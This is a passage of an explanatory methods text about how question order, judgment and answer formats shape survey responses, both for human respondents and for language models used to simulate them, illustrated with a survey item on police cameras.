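### One conversation or many

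Dana can't forget the questions she has already answered, but a researcher can give a language model each item in a fresh conversation. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one question per prompt as the prevailing practice. They found that having models predict answers to related questions together generally improved accuracy and more than halved the text the models had to process. They also put the questions they expected to be easiest first, so that later predictions could draw on more reliable answers. That makes sense for forecasting, but the model then no longer receives the questions in the order that people did.

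Earlier answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 personality items, either separately or in one conversation. Across three runs with reworded answer options, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer every time to 49% of the items when it received them separately and 83% when it could see its earlier answers. The researchers then falsified the record for four of the models, replacing every earlier answer with the middle option. The models had normally chosen that option only two or three times. With the falsified record, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Newer models may copy less, but the test is cheap enough to repeat on whichever model a researcher plans to use.

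Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and measured the change in its answer to another question about the same thing. On average, the inserted answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

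The direction of the effect was hard to predict. In that small model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in every pair of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it did so in only 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, but in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. For some pairs, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby, a first "Yes" can reasonably make a second less likely, but that can't explain why the same pairs behaved so differently under another prompt. Armstrong also kept the question constant and changed only the answer, so the experiment doesn't test priming in the human sense, which comes at least partly from the question, whatever the person answers.

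Swapping the order of two questions tests both influences together. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Kang (2026) cites this poll in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* and reports a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, reading its answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. When probabilities are this close to 0 or 1, changing the order tends either to have no visible effect or to flip the answer, so finding no order effect in such a model is weak evidence that the earlier question had no influence.

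Question order can also shift scores across a whole questionnaire. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), researchers gave Gemini a 36-item questionnaire in a single prompt for each of 1,144 personas, once in random order and three times in the fixed order to measure how much the answers varied between identical runs. Average scores on the five-point scales were 0.05 to 0.30 points higher in random order than in the fixed order. A shift of 0.30 could easily be mistaken for a real difference between two groups.

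The largest comparison of formats comes from Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, who collected 10.8 million answers from ten models. The models played 7,530 participants in an American election survey and rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, in points on that scale, were typical of the larger models in that the format mattered little for individuals and somewhat more for groups:

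| How the model received the items | Average error for individuals | Mismatch with the spread of answers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time in one conversation | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| All in one prompt | 17.7 | 13.6 |
| Each in a separate conversation | 17.9 | 14.7 |

Kreutner and colleagues recommend putting all the items in one prompt by default, partly because it is much faster, but the best format differed among the smaller models. The best format also depends on what the researcher needs. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained two models on real survey answers. When the models answered each item separately, they matched the survey's percentages for single items well, but each simulated person's answers were inconsistent with one another. Showing the models their earlier answers largely fixed this but worsened the match on single items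 in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Suchecki and Florès found the opposite problem with separate calls: their models' answers to different questions were too closely related. The answers varied along about five independent dimensions, while people's varied along nearly ten. This is probably because the same few values in a persona influenced many answers, whereas Huang and colleagues drew each answer independently from the probabilities for somebody of a given background. Separate calls therefore don't guarantee independent answers if every prompt contains the same description.

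### Placing the camera item

The camera item can keep its wording for now, but it should move ahead of any questions on crime, policing or privacy. Dana heard it after questions on crime, which made her more likely to recall the theft. The separate item on facial recognition belongs beside it, and the researcher should randomise the order of the two across respondents. The first item can still influence the second, but randomising prevents that influence from pushing the whole sample in one direction and lets the researcher measure it by comparing the two orders.

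Language models should receive the items in the same orders that people did. A model predicting Dana's answer should receive them in the order Dana did. To measure the model's own answers, the researcher should run both orders several times.

The main run should keep the items in one conversation, with the model's earlier answers visible, because Dana remembers hers. A second run should present the camera item alone. If the two runs give different numbers, the researcher should report both, since neither is the model's "real" attitude independent of context. When predicting an individual's answers, the researcher also has to decide whether to include the person's own earlier answers or the model's guesses in the prompt, because a wrong guess can affect every later prediction.

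Researchers need to record the conditions under which each answer was given. For a language model, they should save the complete input, the order of the items, the model version, the date and the temperature, and should switch off web search and any stored memory of other conversations. For people, they can record the order of the items, the date and whether the person answered by telephone or online, but they can't record everything that might have influenced the answer, such as a news story the person read that morning.

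Questions about experience should come after the opinion, as separate items. An introduction such as "Think of a time when a camera made you feel safe" would bring one kind of memory to mind for people and invite a model to make one up. A suitable follow-up to the camera item is:

> In the past five years, has a video camera in a public place recorded a crime or accident that happened to you? (Yes / No / Don't know)

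Dana would say yes, and her answer would help explain her rating without having influenced it. The researcher should leave this item out when asking for the model's own answers. For persona answers and individual predictions, the item is worth asking only if the supplied text contains the information. Otherwise, the researcher should record the experience as unknown, even if the model gives a convincing "yes".

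## Judgment: combining considerations into an opinion

Asking the camera item before any questions on crime makes one kind of memory less likely to dominate the rest. Dana still has to combine her memories into a single opinion, and someone with the same things in mind could reach a different one.

### Scaling, weighting and combining

Dana's weighted average follows Norman Anderson's theory of information integration. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's summary, the weight of a belief depends on the question and on how credible and important the belief seems. Dana's memory of the bicycle thief counts for a lot when an interviewer asks whether she supports police cameras, but would count for little if the interviewer asked whether the city is likely to install more. Favourability depends on a standard of comparison, so cameras may seem good to Dana compared with empty streets at night but poor compared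 with more officers on patrol.

The combining rule also matters. Suppose Dana has only the bicycle in mind, with a favourability of +4 and a weight of 3, and then remembers the station platform, at +2 with a weight of 1. If she averages, her judgment falls from 4 to 3.5, because the new reason is less favourable than the old one. If she adds, her total rises from 12 to 14. A questionnaire writer who mentions a minor benefit of cameras therefore can't assume it will raise support. The evidence doesn't all favour one rule. Zaller and Feldman build averaging into their model, but one of the studies they cite for it found that voters seemed to choose the candidate with the highest total of likes minus dislikes, which is closer to adding.

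### Opinions as samples

In their 2000 book, Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski combined this account of judgment with the idea that retrieval is a kind of sampling. In the resulting belief-sampling model, an answer is roughly the average of the considerations a person happens to retrieve.

Zaller and Feldman had already built a similar model on three axioms. The ambivalence axiom holds that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. The response axiom holds that they answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Under the accessibility axiom, salience depends partly on chance, and recently used considerations are more likely to come up. Sometimes only one consideration is salient, especially when a person rarely thinks about the issue and the interviewer asks questions quickly.

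A 1987 American study supports the ambivalence axiom. Interviewers asked people about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans in May and again in June. When people were asked to talk about an issue before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of ambivalence over the two interviews.

### Why people change their answers

About half of the respondents in the 1980 panel repeated their answers after six months, and some of the others changed a great deal. Between January and June, 13% switched sides on whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about a fifth of the people who chose the middle of the scale in January chose it again.

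Converse had found similar instability among Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, so people did not seem to be gradually changing their minds. Converse therefore divided people into those with a fixed opinion and those with no opinion (a "non-attitude"), who choose answers at random. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long argument that followed.

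Under this proposal, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been choosing at random, so their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. This prediction was almost exactly right for one question, on power and housing, and close for the others.

Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others reanalysed the data and attributed the changes to vague questions, which add error to the measurement of stable attitudes. Converse objected that politicians had given coherent answers to similar questions. Smith notes that Converse had no repeated interviews with American politicians, and that the questions they answered were often notably different. Smith also points out that a researcher who assumes true attitudes are stable will count every change as error. Smith suggests a continuum between having no opinion and having a firm one. Some people do seem to be hiding that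 they have no opinion, since offering "don't know" typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points.

Belief sampling can account for Converse's results without anybody guessing. If a person's store of considerations stays the same and each interview draws a new sample, answers four years apart should agree as closely as answers two years apart. Zaller and Feldman imagine someone with 80% of her considerations on one side. If she answers from a single consideration each time, she takes that side in 80% of interviews, and any two of her answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). She is also equally likely to switch in either direction, so the direction of a switch doesn't help predict her next answer. People who switched between 1956 and 1958 would therefore show no correlation between 1958 and 1960, as Converse predicted, even if all of them had real considerations.

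The 1987 interviews are better evidence for sampling, because they recorded what people had in mind. In May, a teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. Across the sample, people with considerations on both sides changed their answers more often. On aid to black Americans, 96% of the 71 people whose explanations all pointed the same way in both interviews stayed on the same side, compared with 57% of the seven whose explanations were evenly balanced.

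People rarely showed the conflict within one interview, and how ambivalent a person seemed in a single interview hardly predicted whether she would change her answer. The teacher, for example, sounded certain both times. Asking people once whether they feel torn will therefore miss much of their ambivalence. Zaller and Feldman add that people like the teacher may interpret the question differently each time, which would make this a problem of comprehension as much as of retrieval or judgment.

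### The arithmetic of repeated answers

Test–retest reliability is how closely respondents repeat their answers when asked again. A simplified version of belief sampling shows what affects it. Suppose the average favourability of a person's considerations about cameras varies between people with variance *B*, and each person's individual considerations vary around her own average with variance *W*. Each answer is the plain average of *n* considerations, and a share *q* of those used in the first interview come up again in the second.

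The variance of the answers across people is *B* + *W*/*n*. The covariance between the two interviews is *B*, from people's stable averages, plus *qW*/*n*, from the repeated considerations. The correlation between the two sets of answers is therefore

*r* = (*B* + *qW*/*n*) / (*B* + *W*/*n*)

With *B* = 1 and *W* = 4, values chosen purely for illustration, the formula gives:

| Considerations per answer (*n*) | Share repeated (*q*) | Correlation (*r*) |
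|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The calculation assumes that all considerations have equal weight, that people use the same number of them each time, and that, apart from the overlap, they draw them at random from a large, unchanging store. It also assumes that people score a repeated consideration the same way twice and make no errors in choosing a numerical answer. None of this is exactly true, so the formula can't predict the reliability of the camera item.

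It does show that a correlation of 0.67 can come from people who search their memories thoroughly or from people who think of two things, one of them the same as last time. The thorough answers are better measurements. Under the same assumptions, an answer based on eight considerations correlates 0.82 with the person's average over everything in their memory, while an answer based on two correlates 0.58. The overlap between samples doesn't affect these figures. Asking the same questions about crime before the camera item in both interviews can also raise the questionnaire's reliability, since this would remind people of the same things.

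Zaller and Feldman expected people who follow politics closely to give steadier answers, because they have more considerations to average. Early research did not find this, but later studies that measured political awareness with knowledge tests did.

### Fairness and other standards

Earlier questions can also supply a standard for judging later ones. In an American experiment, interviewers asked whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries to send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Far more people would admit Communist reporters if they had just answered the question about American ones.

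Accounts of the experiment give different figures because researchers ran it more than once. Zaller and Feldman report a rise from 37% to 73%, which Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace to a survey from 1948. Tourangeau and Rasinski report a rise from roughly half to nearly three quarters, citing Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who repeated the experiment in 1980. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, gives counts from Schuman and Presser's data, from which more exact percentages follow. (The column headings in his table seem to be the wrong way round, since they contradict his text.)

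| Survey | Would admit Communist reporters: asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 37% | 73% |
| Schuman and Presser's repeat, definite answers only | 57% | 76% |

Schuman and Presser attribute this effect to a norm of fairness, which the question about American reporters brings to mind. People who are asked first about Communist reporters answer from their feelings about communism, but those who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters see that refusing Russian ones would be unfair.

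The norm can also make people less generous. In Smith's counts, 83% of people wanted Russia to admit American reporters when that question came first, but only 66% did when it followed the one about Communist reporters. The difference was among people who refused to admit Communist reporters. Of these, 40% wanted Russia to admit Americans when the question about Americans came first, and 22% did when it came second. The two groups differ somewhat, however, because the order also affected who refused.

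Stark and colleagues argue that this effect occurs only if people accept the norm, prefer one of the two parties, and don't think of the norm until the second question. They tested this between 2013 and 2015 with questions about whether unions and businesses should be free to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, asking about unions first had raised Americans' support for business contributions by 10 percentage points. In their surveys, it raised support by 4 to 6 points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people preferred contributions from unions. It had no clear effect in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where people did not clearly prefer either.

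Tourangeau and Rasinski class the reporters experiment as an effect on judgment, but acknowledge that the first question changes both what people retrieve (the norm) and how they judge everything else. They also point out that such a change can last if someone realises that a norm applies to a case where she hadn't considered it. Her answer when the item comes second is then not necessarily less accurate than the one she would have given had it come first. A question about whether residents should be free to film police officers on duty could bring a similar norm to mind, so it should come after the camera item.

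An earlier item can also become a standard of comparison. In 1979, 61% of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first, but 48% did when it followed a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. One explanation is that people exclude birth defects from the general question because they have just answered a question about them. That doesn't fit well with Smith's finding that support fell by 13 points both among people who approved of abortion for birth defects and among people who did not. Another explanation is that not wanting more children seems a weak reason by comparison. But Stark and colleagues found drops of about 10 points even in Denmark and Norway, where people supported abortion about equally for either reason.

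Something similar could happen with the two camera items, because ordinary cameras may seem harmless to a person who has just rated facial recognition. Randomising the order of the items, as already planned, lets a researcher measure this effect.

### When a language model's answers vary

Dana's answers vary because different considerations come to mind. If a language model answers the same prompt with 7, then 6, then 8, the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which the researcher controls through the temperature. In the earlier example, the probabilities of 7, 6 and 8 were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If those are the probabilities at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares each before rescaling, which gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. At temperature 0, the answer is always 7. The network and the prompt don't change, so it would be odd to say the model became less ambivalent.

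If a language model writes out reasoning before it answers, different runs may mention different considerations, and its numerical answer may vary with them. This is more like belief sampling, although the researcher would still have to show that the considerations affected the answer.

A constant answer doesn't rule out ambivalence, even in people. One man in the 1987 study opposed government job guarantees in both interviews. The first time, he worried about people who need help and said society has a duty to them. The second time, he gave six reasons why people should get ahead on their own and none on the other side. To find out whether a respondent has reasons on both sides, a researcher has to ask about both. With a language model, the researcher can also add an argument to the prompt and see how much the answer changes.

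### Giving a language model both sides

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models predict people's answers better when the prompt includes conflicting considerations. They took 100 people from the World Values Survey and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion, and described each person by characteristics such as sex, decade of birth, education and religion. Three language models then tried to predict each person's answers in three ways.

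In direct prompting, the language model gave only an answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, it first wrote out reasoning about the person. The third method, CLAIMSIM, roughly imitates retrieval followed by judgment. For each characteristic, the language model generated five claims about the question and summarised where they agreed and conflicted. It then received all the summaries and reasoned from them to an answer.

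The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the person's own on gender and politics:

| Model and topic | Direct | Chain-of-thought | CLAIMSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, gender | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Qwen 3, gender | 40 | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen 3, politics | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 4, gender | 33 | 42 | 40 |
| Llama 4, politics | 35 | 32 | 29 |

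Yu and colleagues describe all three methods as only slightly better than chance. CLAIMSIM produced more varied answers, but variety is useful only if it resembles the variety among real people. CLAIMSIM's distribution of answers was the closest to the real one in five of nine comparisons. In another, Qwen 3 on gender, it was about twice as far off as chain-of-thought.

The researchers conclude that language models cannot reason well over conflicting claims. In their example, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. CLAIMSIM generated one claim that supported agreeing and another that supported disagreeing, and the language model answered "disagree". But better reasoning might not have helped. Many men of that age and education would disagree with the statement, and the description doesn't indicate how this man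 weighed the two claims. With so little information about each person, even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong.

A stronger finding is that, for half of the questions, the claims supported the same view whoever the person was. For example, on whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, the language models produced only claims in favour, for every demographic group. A weighted average of favourable considerations is always favourable, so no set of weights could turn these claims into opposition to surveillance. A persona answer that seems to show poor judgment may therefore result from the model's failure to produce any opposing considerations. All three language models are now well behind the best ones, and none was trained to reason at length, so researchers should repeat the test on the model they use.

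### Items that show how people weigh cameras

The camera item can keep its wording, but a single number doesn't show how a respondent reached it. Somebody may answer 5 because she has no strong feelings about cameras or because she has strong reasons on both sides. Three kinds of follow-up item can help distinguish these two cases.

One kind asks how much particular reasons matter, and in which direction. The direction is necessary because Dana and the civil liberties campaigner might both call it very important that the police can look back at recordings, she because they caught a thief and the campaigner because they show where people have been. A suitable item is:

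> For each statement, please say whether it makes you more favourable to these cameras, less favourable, or makes no difference. If it makes a difference, is the difference small, medium or large?
>
> - The police can look back at the recordings after a crime.
> - The cameras record everyone who passes.
> - People can see that the cameras are there at night.
> - The cameras cost money to run.

Researchers can score each answer from −3 to +3. The score combines favourability and weight, since people probably can't report the two separately. A respondent with no strong feelings will have scores near zero, while one with strong reasons on both sides will have large positive and negative scores. Researchers should randomise the order of the statements.

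A trade-off item makes respondents choose between things they value. On a scale from 1 to 10, people can support cameras and, in another item, support privacy just as strongly. The following item makes them give up one for the other:

> In one city, the police run cameras like these and solve 20 of every 100 street robberies. In another city, there are no such cameras and the police solve 15 of every 100. The cities are otherwise alike. Which arrangement do you prefer?

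The researcher can replace 20 with 16 or 30 for some randomly chosen respondents. The faster the preference for cameras rises with this number, the more weight people are giving to solved robberies. A language model can answer every version, each in a fresh conversation. If it prefers the cameras at 16 but not at 30, its answers do not reflect a sensible trade-off.

The remaining kind of item asks what would change the respondent's answer. An open question avoids suggesting a reason, but the replies are hard to compare, so it is better to name a specific change:

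> Suppose the recordings turned out to be too blurred to identify anyone. On the same scale from 1 to 10, how much would you then support the police running these cameras?

If Dana has the bicycle, the station platform and the petition in mind, her weighted average is 1, or about 6 on the item's scale. If the recordings were blurred, the bicycle would no longer be a reason, and her average would fall to −2, or about 4. Somebody who supports cameras because they make her feel safe at night might hardly change her answer. HugAgent also includes hypothetical changes like this.

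People may be wrong about how they would react, so the researcher should give a separate group the original camera item with the blurred recordings stated as a fact. If that group's average rating is much higher than the predicted average, the people who made the predictions overestimated how much the recordings matter to them. The same comparison works for a language model in fresh conversations.

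All of these items should come after both camera ratings, because the statements would otherwise give people considerations they had not retrieved themselves. For persona answers, the list of reasons is also a quick check for the one-sidedness that Yu and colleagues found. If the answers for every persona, including the civil liberties campaigner, show that being able to look back at recordings makes them more favourable, the language model's ratings are likely to overstate support among the people who object most.

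## Response: turning an opinion into a recorded answer

After weighing her considerations, Dana still had to give a number. In the telephone interview, she mapped her judgment to a 7 and then edited it down to a 6. Clearer answer options can make mapping easier, but they will not prevent editing, which depends on what respondents think an answer reveals about them.

### Fitting a judgment to a scale

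The camera item still doesn't define 1. Dana took it to mean complete opposition. Someone else could take it to mean no support, because the item asks only how much people support the cameras. On Dana's reading, her original judgment of about 1.3 on the scale from −5 to +5 corresponds to 6.7. On the other reading, it is about a quarter of the way from no support to complete support, which corresponds to 3.4. Two people with the same opinion could therefore give answers more than three points apart.

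Labels on the points help with this, and they may also reduce the influence of nearby items. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and Robert Wyer in which a ranking task drew people's attention to an extreme example. Afterwards, people rated other things as more extreme too, but not when every point on the rating scale had a label. Tourangeau and Rasinski infer that the ranking task affected mapping, since labels would probably not have removed the effect if the judgment itself had changed.

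Other features of the answer options also affect people. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, collected several of these effects from earlier research in order to test them on language models:

- People tend to agree with a statement when the options are "agree" and "disagree".
- They may answer differently when a question asks about forbidding something instead of not allowing it, although the two mean the same.
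- When they read a list of options, they favour those near the top.
- If a scale has no middle option, answers tend to stay close to the centre and not move to the extremes.
- If it has a middle option but no "don't know", some people without an opinion choose the middle.

People who hear the options read aloud tend to favour the last ones instead, so Dana's telephone interview and an online survey could produce different answers for this reason alone.

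### Reading an answer from a language model

A language model produces token probabilities and text, which the researcher has to turn into a number. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of doing this. They gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real respondents to four surveys and collected 32 million predicted answers. Three of the surveys were about voting in American and German elections, and the fourth had seven questions about social and cultural change.

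One popular method infers the model's answer from the probabilities of the first token in its reply. These can mislead if the model would have begun with a phrase such as "My answer is", because the probability of starting with "7" is then a poor guide to the number that would have followed. On a scale from 1 to 10, a high probability for "1" could also mean either end of the scale, because some models split 10 into two tokens, "1" and "0".

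In a forced choice, the software blocks every token that doesn't belong to one of the answer options. Researchers can also let the model write some reasoning before it chooses. They can instead ask it to state a probability for every option, such as 20% for "slightly support". The model writes these percentages as text, and they may not match the token probabilities inside the network. Alternatively, the model can reply in its own words, and the researcher then assigns the reply to an option. Ahnert and colleagues had the same model classify the replies.

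The table shows how much better four of the methods did than first-token probabilities across the four surveys, in standard deviations of each measure:

| Method | Match with individuals' answers | Match with the spread of answers in groups | Agreement when the options' order or labels change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Reasoning, then forced choice | 1.58 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
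| Stated probabilities | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.66 |
| Free text, classified afterwards | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

Methods that restrict the model's output did best overall, and having the model give a probability for each answer matched groups' answers best. A likely reason is that a forced choice discards minority opinions. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description support a policy. If the model always picks the most likely answer, the recorded support will be unanimous, while probabilities can show the 60/40 split.

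Writing out reasoning did not consistently help. When Ahnert and colleagues also switched on the built-in reasoning of two Qwen 3 models, the match with groups sometimes got worse. They tested only the models' default reasoning, so a prompt that guided the reasoning might do better.

They recommend trying restricted methods first and advise against token probabilities. For an item like the one on cameras, the evidence for forced choice is weaker than these averages suggest. In the three election surveys, forced choice raised the F1 score for individuals by 0.15 to 0.24 compared with first-token probabilities. In the survey on social change, the only one with a rating scale, the gain was 0.015, which could be due to chance. Reasoning followed by a choice raised the score by 0.05 in that survey.

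### Turning free text into a rating

If a model answers in words, the researcher must convert the words into a number. Semantic-similarity rating does this by comparing the reply with anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. It uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, sets out the calculation. With **r** for the reply's vector and **a**ᵢ for the vector of anchor *i*, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

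*s*ᵢ = (**r** · **a**ᵢ) / (|**r**| |**a**ᵢ|)

All the anchors are about the same topic, so their similarities to the reply are usually within about 0.1 of one another. The next step stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With *t*ᵢ for the stretched similarity, each scale point then gets the weight

*p*ᵢ = exp(*t*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ/τ)

A smaller τ gives more weight to the closest anchor. The rating is the weighted average of the scale points, rounded to a whole number. In one of Vera Pichardo's examples, a hypothetical customer says that ordering again depends on what the shop has. The answer's raw similarities to the anchors range only from 0.81 to 0.90. After stretching, the anchor for 3 on a five-point scale scores 1, and the next closest scores 0.31. With τ at 0.2, the anchor for 3 gets more than 90% of the weight, so the rating is 3.

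The wording of the anchors made the largest difference to accuracy. Vera Pichardo first tested 17 replies written by people. Anchors in questionnaire language, such as "I am very dissatisfied", gave the expected rating for 9 replies. Anchors in everyday language, such as "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time", gave it for 14, a difference of only five replies. The questionnaire anchors shared so much of their wording that their vectors were hard to tell apart. On a larger set of 69 replies, the everyday anchors gave the expected rating 67% of the time, or 77% with another embedding model.

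Language models rated the same 69 replies more accurately. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the expected rating 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. Vera Pichardo's argument for semantic similarity is that it is independent of the model that wrote the reply, whereas a model that rates its own replies is marking its own homework. To test whether this matters, Vera Pichardo had Claude write 345 replies, each meant to express a particular rating, and compared three ways of rating them:

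| Rater | Matched the intended rating | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.229 |
| Semantic similarity | 50% | +0.08 | 0.870 |

Claude tended to rate its own replies slightly too low. GPT-4o rated them too low by nearly the same amount, so self-rating doesn't explain most of the pattern. Vera Pichardo calls the small variance of the language models' errors "compression" and treats it as a bias, but researchers want a rater to make small errors. Adding the square of the average error to the variance gives a mean squared error of 0.27 for Claude and 0.88 for semantic similarity. Semantic similarity is better only when the researcher averages many replies, because its errors then mostly cancel out. The intended rating is also an imperfect standard, since Claude may sometimes have written a reply that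 didn't express it.

Evidence from real surveys is more favourable to semantic similarity, at least for groups. Vera Pichardo reports that Maier and colleagues, who proposed the method, compared its results with 9,300 people's answers to surveys about personal care products. The method reproduced the spread of those answers better than a language model's ratings of its own text did. It would be difficult to write ten anchors for the camera item that an embedding model could tell apart, so the method is better suited to a shorter scale.

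### Whether models share human response biases

In 2023, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models, especially the smaller ones, tended to favour or avoid the answer labelled "A", regardless of its content. Much early research was therefore mistaken in taking a model's chosen option at face value.

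When the researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options, models without extra training to follow instructions gave nearly equal probability to every answer to every question. Americans' answers are evenly split on some questions but not others. They are divided almost equally by sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The answers of models with the extra training varied more from question to question, but GPT-4's were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

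Such census questions make little sense for a model with no persona, but the researchers found related problems in opinion surveys. A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree most with the groups that are most evenly divided. Apparent agreement with a group may therefore reflect how divided the group is more than the model's opinions.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested the human effects listed above on nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, using 2,578 pairs of questions. No model showed all five effects in the human direction. Typing errors, which make little difference to people, significantly changed every model's answers. The Llama 2 models trained on human preferences were less sensitive to the changes that affect people, but more sensitive to typing errors.

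Later tests found order effects more consistently. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, using the original wording and eleven altered versions and repeating each 25 times. All nine models chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than twenty times as often. People who hear the options read aloud also tend to favor later ones, although the models received the options as text.

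Larger models were more stable. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change, while Llama 3.2 1B did so less than 5% of the time. Most models were also less stable on 10-point scales than on 4-point scales, though this may be partly because an exact match is harder with more options. Adding a middle option moved the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral 7B towards the centre, but had inconsistent or no effects on the smaller models.

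In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a small Phi-3 model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 1.8 points on the camera item's scale. To deal with this, the researchers reversed the options in half of the runs and converted those answers back to the original scale.

Order effects are smaller in some recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to give way to users, tested six of them. Listing an answer first made it only 2.1 percentage points more likely on average. In 83% of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 runs, including 12 with the options reversed. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points in a yes/no format, so researchers still need to check the model they use.

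Researchers should also check for the leanings towards "yes" or "no" described earlier. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* finds that these persist in current models, including reasoning models, and describes a simple test in which the model is given the answer format with no real content. If the description of the cameras is replaced by "N/A" and the model still prefers "support", the preference comes from the format.

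Models may also use the scale differently from people in ways that reversing the options won't correct. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose an extreme option in 27% of their answers and GPT-5.4 mini in only 2.4%. Every language model in the study used the extremes less than people did and distinguished less sharply between statements and oppositely worded ones. If a campaigner answers 1 and a model predicting her answer gives 3, the model may have judged her view correctly but avoided the end of the scale.

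The answer format can even change which model appears more biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models the same questions as multiple choice, statements to rate and open questions. In one short scene from BBQ, a test for stereotypes, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version but answered "The boy" in free text. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths.

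Across all the BBQ questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. One reason is that free text lets a model avoid taking a position. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that the formats also pose slightly different tasks, because rating a statement about the boy doesn't require a choice between him and the girl. Their results are a good reason to use more than one format, although they don't identify the correct one.

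### Editing and social desirability

Tourangeau and Rasinski describe two pressures that lead people to edit their answers. One is the pressure to look consistent, which is strongest when the items are obviously related and people care about the issue. The other is the pressure to look moderate. People who have just given several answers in favour of legal abortion might oppose it in the next one to show that they are not partisans.

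Editing for consistency can resemble priming, because both bring a later answer closer to earlier ones. But editing should be stronger when related questions are asked together, whereas priming was stronger in the abortion experiments when the questions were scattered. Moving the camera item ahead of the privacy questions should reduce both. Dana then has no earlier answers about privacy to stay consistent with, so she has no reason to change her 7 to a 6.

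People also edit their answers to look respectable, which researchers call social desirability bias. A factorial survey can reduce this bias by asking people to rate short descriptions, or vignettes, whose details vary at random. For example, a participant playing a landlord rates how likely she is to invite a flat-hunter to a viewing, based on the flat-hunter's job, hobby, gender and other details. Researchers can then calculate how much her ratings change when the flat-hunter is described as trans, without asking her opinion of trans people.

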